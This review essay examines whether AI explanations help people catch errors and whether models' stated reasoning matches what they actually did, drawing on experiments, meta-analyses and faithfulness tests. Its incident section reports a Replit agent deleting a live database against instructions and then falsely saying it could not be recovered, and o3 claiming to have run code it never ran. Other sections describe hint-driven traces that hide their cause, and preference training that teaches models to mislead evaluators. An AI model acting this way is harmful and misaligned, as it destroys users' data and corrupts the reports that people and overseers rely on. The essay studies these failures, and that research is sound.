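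### Checking the reasons against the problem

The contrast fits the argument that explanations help people only as far as people can use them to verify the answer. If an AI explains that an argument mistakes a correlation for a cause, the reader can check this against the passage. A paragraph about rotating shapes is harder to check against the picture, so the reader may find it easier just to accept it.

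This condition also helps explain several other results. Readers most often caught errors they could find without outside knowledge, such as a conclusion that contradicted the explanation's own figures. Sources helped when people opened them and compared them with the answer. Readers had no way to check an invented baseball statistic or a long explanation of an unfamiliar exam question.

But people don't always check an explanation when they can. They could have caught the error about Brazil by noticing that 213 million is about half of 430 million. Yet across the three questions with contradictory explanations, people accepted the wrong answer about seven times in ten. Explanations may also help people who can't easily check them. Palod and colleagues chose problems that their participants would struggle to verify, yet people who saw reasoning traces accepted more right answers without accepting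 more wrong ones. They may have picked up on signs of quality in the text, or the result may be due to chance.

None of these experiments varied only how easy an explanation was to check. The maze studies came closest, by giving people the same path as a drawing or as written directions. The two tasks in Cohen and colleagues' research differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of ease of checking, and the participants were students. Doctors and other professionals have expertise that may help them check an explanation or make them too confident that they can.

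A cleaner test would give people the same wrong answer with two different justifications. For the car journey, one could be the chatbot's original claim that equal distances make the two speeds count equally. The other could assume a 120 km road, work out that the car covers 240 km in five hours, and still conclude that it averages 50 km/h. Both justifications are fluent and wrong, but anyone who divides 240 by five will see the error in the second. If being able to check a justification affects whether people accept it, fewer should accept the second.

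## Studies of professionals and pooled results

Experiments suggest that expertise protects professionals from bad AI explanations in some cases but leaves them open to many of the same errors as students. Expertise should offer more protection than a student's general knowledge, because a doctor can compare an AI's reasons with the patient's X-ray and a data scientist knows how models go wrong.

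### Doctors with a biased AI

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They judged two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the AI. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model relied on.

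Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or took away.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, a gain that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave about a third of the original loss.

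According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But unlike a path drawn through the wall of a maze, a highlighted patch of bone doesn't make the error obvious. It shows which area the model used but not how that area affected its output, and a busy clinician may assume that there was a good reason for using it. Regulatory guidance had recommended explanations as a safeguard. These explanations failed as one, but they did not backfire, since accuracy was no worse with them.

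The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar result with an AI that was not deliberately biased. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the influential parts of the scan. The highlighting did not improve accuracy significantly over the prediction alone. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered (15.7%) to be at low risk of bias, so the evidence on medical images is weaker than the number of papers suggests.

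Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell by about 60 points, from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by about 37 points, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment tested advice without explanations, so it shows how large an effect an explanation would have to counteract, but not whether an explanation would make that effect larger.

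### Language-model explanations for radiologists

A language model can write out its reasons, which gives a doctor more to evaluate than a highlighted image does. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists, who had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI help. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

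| Format | Model's first choice correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (n.s.) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | +2.5 points (n.s.) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with a wrong explanation.

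Step-by-step reasoning did best, beating the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures don't support that explanation well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The advantage may instead come from radiologists accepting more correct diagnoses, or from the model itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

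Two attempts to separate these possibilities had different results. When the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the bare diagnosis (p = 0.016). When they kept only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The second comparison is fairer but discards the cases where the format could matter most.

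The ranked list result is more worrying because doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. Radiologists who saw one followed the model's wrong first choice at least twice as often as the other groups did. Lay participants in Si and colleagues' study caught more errors when they read arguments for both sides, but they didn't know which side ChatGPT favoured, whereas the radiologists could see the model's first choice. Length can't explain why the list misled radiologists more than the step-by-step explanations did, since both were about 200 words long. But the model made its errors on different cases in each format, seven with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, and some of those errors may have been harder to spot.

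### People who know how AI works

Radiologists know medicine but not necessarily AI. Two older studies asked whether people who know about AI read its explanations more carefully.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in plain English, another just announced its moves ("I will stand still"), and the third displayed a column of unlabelled numbers, which were the model's estimates of how good each possible move was. These estimates determined what the robot did but didn't show why one move was better than another, and nobody told the participants what the numbers were.

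Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements, but ranked the robot that displayed them as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, but few worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number. Their training should have helped them question the numbers, but it seems to have made them assume the mathematics behind the numbers was sound.

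Some of the people without AI training were impressed for a different reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". But as a group they had less confidence in the numerical robot than in the one that announced its moves. Incomprehensible detail can therefore make a system seem intelligent without making people willing to rely on it. Ehsan and colleagues collected rankings and comments, so their study can't show whether either group would have accepted a wrong answer.

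Data scientists use explanations to find faults in models before anyone relies on them. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted or chosen six common problems for them to find. For example, they had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

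Each participant used one of two popular tools that charted how each fact affected the predictions. They found only 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four of the 11 questioned the spike at 38. Another saw it and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular, which is a reason to think a tool works but not that the model it explains does.

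The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them doctored charts, in which the names had been rearranged so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts had some effect. But few of them voiced suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as people who saw the real charts. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled, and people read the charts more accurately when the underlying model was simple enough to display directly.

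### Explanations in the pooled results

The results of a single experiment may depend on its task or participants. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and tests whether features such as explanations are associated with better or worse outcomes.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations so that researchers can compare different tasks. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

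Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations. That goes further than the evidence, because the analysis compared experiments that had explanations with different experiments that didn't. It also grouped all kinds of explanation together, including a path through a maze and a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The researchers suspected that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

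The same team has since automated the process in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar, as people working with AI did better than people alone (a gain of 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (a loss of 0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

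This is the best pooled evidence that explanations from current kinds of AI are associated with better performance, but it doesn't show that the explanations cause the improvement. The analysis was exploratory, the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and systems that provide explanations may differ from other systems in other ways. A larger gain also doesn't mean that people caught more errors. In the invented example of 100 answers, accuracy rose even though the user caught fewer.

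### What an average can hide

An average effect close to zero can mean that explanations do nothing in any setting, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others. For example, if explanations raised accuracy by eight points in five experiments and lowered it by eight points in another five, the average effect would be zero even though explanations made a difference in all ten. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to look at how much the results vary.

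In the 2024 meta-analysis they varied enormously. A statistic called *I*² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, and for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI it was 97.7%. One of the pooled studies shows how different the outcomes could be even with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
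|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people made the AI's results worse by overruling it when it was right. In the bird task, people and the AI did better together than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This supports the idea that expertise protects people, provided that they are better at the task than the AI, which is becoming less common.

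The effect of explanations can also depend on the task, as Cohen and colleagues found with logic questions and visual puzzles.

### Why pooled trust ratings miss overreliance

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies, mostly of older, non-generative systems. They found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

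Here too the results varied, with an *I*² of 78%. But *I*² measures the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies, not the size of those differences. The variance that Atf and Lewis report implies a true correlation between roughly 0 and 0.37 in most settings. So in this case the small average probably doesn't hide many settings in which explanations greatly reduce trust, and the link seems to be weak nearly everywhere.

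Even a strong link between explanations and trust would not show whether explanations are good for users. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, in which users typically rate a system as a whole. Suppose two chatbots begin to explain their answers, and users' trust in each rises by half a point. Users of one now accept more of its right answers, while users of the other accept more of its wrong ones. The questionnaires would show the same rise for both, and pooling thousands of them would measure that rise more precisely without showing which users the explanations had helped.

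Ratings can even show an effect in the wrong direction, as they did for the most accurate classifier in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues. A meta-analysis could detect overreliance by pooling the rates at which participants accepted wrong AI outputs, but only from experiments that report those rates.

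## Tests and case reports: does the model's account match what it did?

Experiments on people show what readers do with an explanation, but not whether it matches what the model did. The radiologists could check an AI's reasons against the scan, but not against the model's own calculation. Researchers can get closer to that calculation by changing the question, the model or the reasoning trace and seeing what happens to the answer.

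### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers give a model a reason to choose a particular answer, then check whether its explanation mentions that reason. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested, and found that the cues changed models' answers but the explanations didn't mention them.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave a similar test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor with expertise in chemistry believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model now answers B, the hint probably caused the change. Another AI model then reads the reasoning trace and judges whether it relied on the professor's opinion. If the trace argues for B purely from chemistry, it counts as unfaithful. The faithfulness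 rate is the share of these changed answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The models Young tested did so in 69.7% of 10,276 changed answers, but the rate varied widely between models. The table shows five of them. Its last two columns come from a cruder search for telltale words, such as "professor", in the trace and in the final answer.

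| Model | Trace acknowledged the hint (AI judge) | Telltale words in trace | Telltale words in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Someone who saw only GPT-OSS's final answers would never have learned about the hints. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they know, but the answer format could also explain it. The models were instructed to select one answer, and a short answer may leave out all of the reasons, including the hint.

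The rate for R1 is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge was more lenient. The choice of judge matters. A second method counted a trace as faithful if it matched a phrase such as "professor said", and it put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint alone, the judge gave 53.9% and phrase matching gave 97.3%. I wouldn't put much weight on any single percentage from this kind of test, though even the lenient method found many traces that left the hint out.

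How often models acknowledged the hint also depended on its type. They did so in 35.5% of cases when the hint was that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and in 79.4% when it was that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out a problem for any test that alters a question. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter its answer. Some of the switches to the hinted answer may therefore have had nothing to do with the hint.

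The test also works only if models follow the hints. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test of reasoning faithfulness, because its newer models rarely misbehaved in the ways that earlier tests relied on. But recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models still switch to wrong answers when a hint points to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models do so relatively often and rarely mention the hint. For many of the newest models, companies release only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether a hint missing from the summary was also missing from the full reasoning.

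### Influences nobody planted as a hint

The same method can find influences that matter more in real decisions than a note from a Stanford professor. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university places. They changed one detail of an application at a time and looked for changes that affected the decision but didn't appear among the model's reasons.

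Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debts that were too high relative to income, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. It didn't mention religion either time. The rejected applicant would have been told that the debts were the obstacle, although the model had accepted them in the other application.

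Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A single pair could differ by chance, but this difference was far too consistent for that. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. A gap of 3.7 points means that religion left most decisions unchanged, and the debts may well have counted against the applicant too. About a third of the other influences that the method flagged are less certain, because their confidence intervals included zero.

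### Taking the explanation at its word

Researchers can test what an explanation claims instead of looking for what it omits. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) did this with six small models. In one case, a model was asked which of two films had the director who died later, and it could choose from six films with short profiles. It said that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence that did, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference, which shows that the stated reason did matter in this case.

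A model's account didn't always match what it did. Adding the fact that a model had called missing changed its choice significantly more than adding an irrelevant sentence, but only in one of three versions of the experiment. In a small pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained what the model said was missing, and a reader could have caught those errors by looking at the profile.

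A good explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and explains why. A second model predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient of a different age, once without the explanation and once with it. If age was decisive, a faithful explanation should include that and improve the prediction.

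Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, it gains 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%. The measured gains were between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about how it made decisions. People may learn less from explanations, which gave them only about 5% of the possible gain in the earlier experiment on predicting GPT-4's answers. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different.

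Some explanations were misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied that it would continue.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictor models guess wrongly after reading it. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the smallest model, though some of those guesses might have been wrong without the explanation too. When predicting people's incomes, models were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The models therefore seem to have had trouble explaining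 how they used the most relevant facts, rather than trying to hide prejudice.

### Looking inside the model

In all these tests, researchers infer the cause of an answer from changes in the model's behaviour. They can also trace parts of the calculation directly, but so far only for short, simple tasks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

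The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from human-written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding. Like the unfaithful explanation of 5!, this one could still teach a child the subject. But someone using it to predict the model's mistakes would look for forgotten carries, which can't be the cause if the model never carries.

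The result was more worrying on a harder problem, where the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and the user said the answer seemed to be 4. The model couldn't easily calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, then reported that number as though it had calculated the cosine. When the user suggested a different answer, it found a different cosine to match. But when the model needed the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, its internal steps matched the written ones, and a wrong suggestion from the user didn't change the result.

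This is the most direct evidence that a written calculation can be invented to fit an answer, but it comes from a handful of examples in a model that is now old. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that it takes hours of human work to understand what the model does with a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers can't yet check a long reasoning trace this way.

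### Right answers after meaningless traces

A reasoning trace looks like the working that leads to an answer, and models often do better when they write one. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the trace has to make sense to help in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. An ordinary search program solved each training maze and logged the squares it considered. For each square, it added the distance travelled to an estimate of the distance left, and it explored the squares with the lowest totals first. The models learned to write such a log before giving a path.

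A log's advantage over English is that software can check every line. For example, a log is invalid if any line records exploring a wall. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on mismatched logs, pairing each maze and its correct path with a log from a different maze.

| Training data | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths with correct logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
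| Paths with logs from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The model that learned from mismatched logs did slightly better than the one that learned from correct logs, although its traces never described a valid search of the maze it was solving. On another type of maze its lead was much larger, 89.1% to 56.2%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces must be consistent to help, but don't need to be correct.

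One possible explanation comes from *State over Tokens* (2025), which argues that the words in a trace store intermediate results that the model reads back as it continues. On this view, the words' role in the computation needn't match their meaning in English, just as a knot in a handkerchief can remind someone to buy milk without describing milk.

The models trained on correct logs mostly wrote valid traces, at least on mazes like those they had practised on. On the hardest mazes, only 51.8% of the solved ones had a valid trace. The experiment shows that a useful trace can be meaningless, but not that traces usually are. Commercial models learn from human writing as well as from solved problems, which may make their traces depend more on what the words mean. But Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they adapted a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text.

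This complicates the finding that readers of reasoning traces accepted more correct answers. A trace could help someone guess whether an answer is correct without describing how the model reached it.

### Is an incomplete account a false one?

No explanation can mention everything. A bank that lists three reasons for refusing a loan hasn't lied just because its model used forty facts. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse leaving something out with misreporting it.

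They first ran a hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces counted as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same traces, including one that replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis. If the answer changes, the trace must have contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful traces in many of the conditions, and for as many as 60% in one. They also found that traces could pass on part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. So a trace can contribute to the model's answer and still omit what led the model toward it.

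Zaman and Srivastava also argue, less convincingly, that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was only incompleteness. They had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several traces would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. But the chance of at least one mention always rises with more traces, unless mentions are extremely rare. If each trace mentions the hint 10% of the time, 16 independent traces give a chance of 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or 81%. A user normally reads only one trace, which in this example would omit the hint nine times out of ten. For two other kinds of hint, extra traces made little difference.

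The objection is still good, and it changes what a hint test can prove. An omission matters if knowing the missing fact would have changed what the reader did. Most people would want to know that a professor's supposed opinion had decided the answer, or that religion had affected a loan. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations of its loan decisions were also inconsistent as well as incomplete, because they treated the same level of debt first as a reason to refuse and then as something to overlook.

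Explanations may be more faithful when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. If a model has to write down partial results and use them to multiply two long numbers, altering one of those results should change the final answer. Adding 36 and 59 needed no written steps, so the explanation didn't have to match the calculation. This would be a reason to trust the written steps for a hard problem more than the justification of an easy answer.

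This argument has limits too. Arcuschin and colleagues note that even necessary steps may not contain everything that influenced the answer. Written steps can also be necessary without meaning what a reader would take them to mean. In the maze experiment, training with traces raised the share of mazes solved from 10% to 83%, even though each trace described the wrong maze.

### Can models observe themselves?

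A model can report its reasons reliably only if it has some access to them. Philosophers call a person's special way of knowing their own mental states "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes, for example, that you can know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. A language model would have the equivalent if it could detect something about itself that an outsider could not work out from the same text.

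A correct answer on such a test doesn't always show self-knowledge. One experiment found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. This seemed like self-knowledge, but Song and colleagues later showed that the model was relying on clues in the sentence that any reader could use, such as odd wording, which suggests a high temperature.

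In 2025, Binder and colleagues reported better evidence of self-knowledge. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second on examples of the first model's behaviour. The first was better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour. But Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's stated judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

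In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a known concept, inserted it while a model was working, and asked the model about its internal state. Models sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept, which they couldn't have found by reading because it wasn't in the text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best.

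However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from tampering with their input text. The models may have detected an anomaly without identifying its source. In another test, models had to predict labels based on their own internal activity, and simple programs given only the input text did just as well.

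Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They attribute this to self-knowledge, but it could also happen without the model observing itself. For example, if a model has learned to treat age as important in heart disease, that could lead it both to base its diagnosis on age and to mention age when explaining the diagnosis.

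*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. It also cites a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. People, like models, can therefore be unreliable when they explain themselves. Developers might be able to make models' accounts more reliable, since *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites several studies that trained models to report their internal states.

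The positive results show that a model can sometimes notice a concept that a researcher has inserted, but such a model may still be unable to tell the loan applicant why it refused the loan. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it could, because a model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, without a record of how it made the decision.

### Three incidents outside the laboratory

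In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code for customers. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. When he asked about the deletion, the agent wrote that it had panicked, and that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the project back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and confirmed that the company kept backups that customers could restore.

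The rollback disproved the agent's claim about recovery, and a user who had believed that claim might have given up on the data. No comparable evidence can confirm or disprove the agent's other statement, about its "panic". A person might explain such a mistake that way, but Lemkin could not learn from it how to stop the agent from making the mistake again.

The following month, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Once the account was back, some of Grok's replies attributed the suspension to its accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Others cited a technical fault or X's rules on hateful conduct. Musk, whose company also owned X, said that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason for it. He had an interest in playing down the political explanation, so his statement doesn't settle what happened.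 But Grok could reliably explain the suspension only if it had access to the reason, and its conflicting answers suggest that it didn't.

In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found a more systematic problem in an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run code, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT, although it had no tool for running code in these tests. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 gave one that wasn't prime and described how it had tested it. When the user pointed out the error, o3 blamed a copying mistake instead of admitting that it hadn't run a test.

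Transluce suggested that the problem arose partly because the model could no longer see its reasoning from earlier in the conversation. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to reconstruct the method or make one up. If that is right, even a model that could introspect perfectly on its current state would have had trouble answering.

Anecdotes like Lemkin's and Grok's can't show how often models give false accounts, because people share spectacular failures and seldom post a correct explanation of a routine error. The way a user asks also affects the answer, and screenshots often leave out the earlier conversation. Transluce's report is stronger evidence, since its researchers looked for false accounts across many conversations and knew which tools the model had. But it concerned a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, and none of these cases included a comparison with users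 who got no explanation.

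## Training experiments: why models learn to explain this way

OpenAI's o3 described tests of prime numbers that it had never run, but researchers can't tell from its conversations why it learned to do this. To find causes, they train a model in a known way and compare the result with the original.

### Rewarding what people prefer

Developers commonly use preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn a language model into a chatbot. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and uses this to score any answer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The reward model may learn to favour anything the chosen answers have in common, such as length or a confident tone.

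Suppose 100 people choose between two answers to the question about the car's average speed, a bare "48" and the fluent argument for 50. Twenty people work out the answer and choose 48. If 90% of the other 80 choose the fluent argument, it wins by 72 votes to 28, and training pushes the chatbot towards explanations like it. But if 50 people work out the answer, the argument gets only 45 votes and loses. Preference training therefore probably encourages persuasive errors mainly where few people check the answer. Satisfaction ratings won't reveal the problem if people like empty explanations as much as informative ones.

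### When evaluators are easily misled

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and students had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked.

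For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because students tended to check programs with a few simple ones. Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but hardly made the models more accurate.

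| | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong-acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On a question about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

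The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the student evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set and was clear enough for them to find the mistake easily. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often when wrong.

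However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems with the setup. During training, the code cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. Under those conditions, a model has little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn to write answers that sound correct.

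Their full critique on ICLR Blogposts describes rerunning the version with the general reward model. They supplied the whole passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the model's remaining errors may still have become more convincing. They also found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't rerun that experiment.

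Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. The experiment is therefore evidence about what models learn when neither the model nor its judge can tell which answer is right, but only weak evidence that preference training usually makes explanations more misleading.

### Claims that ignore the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to study another case in which users couldn't check the AI's claims. A shopper wants a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone, but can see only the prices and has to ask an AI assistant about the rest. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards whether it is true.

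The researchers compared small Llama models from Meta before and after training for shoppers' immediate satisfaction. When the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, it claimed otherwise 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information didn't show whether the product had the feature, the assistant claimed it did 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards.

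After training, the model's claims to shoppers were less closely tied to the probabilities it assigned them, so it hadn't simply become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated those probabilities by asking the model multiple-choice questions. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the probabilities and the model's claims. The index is near 0 if the model consistently asserts either what it rates as probable or, as a liar would, the opposite. It is near 1 if the claims are unrelated to the probabilities. Training raised the index by 0.285.

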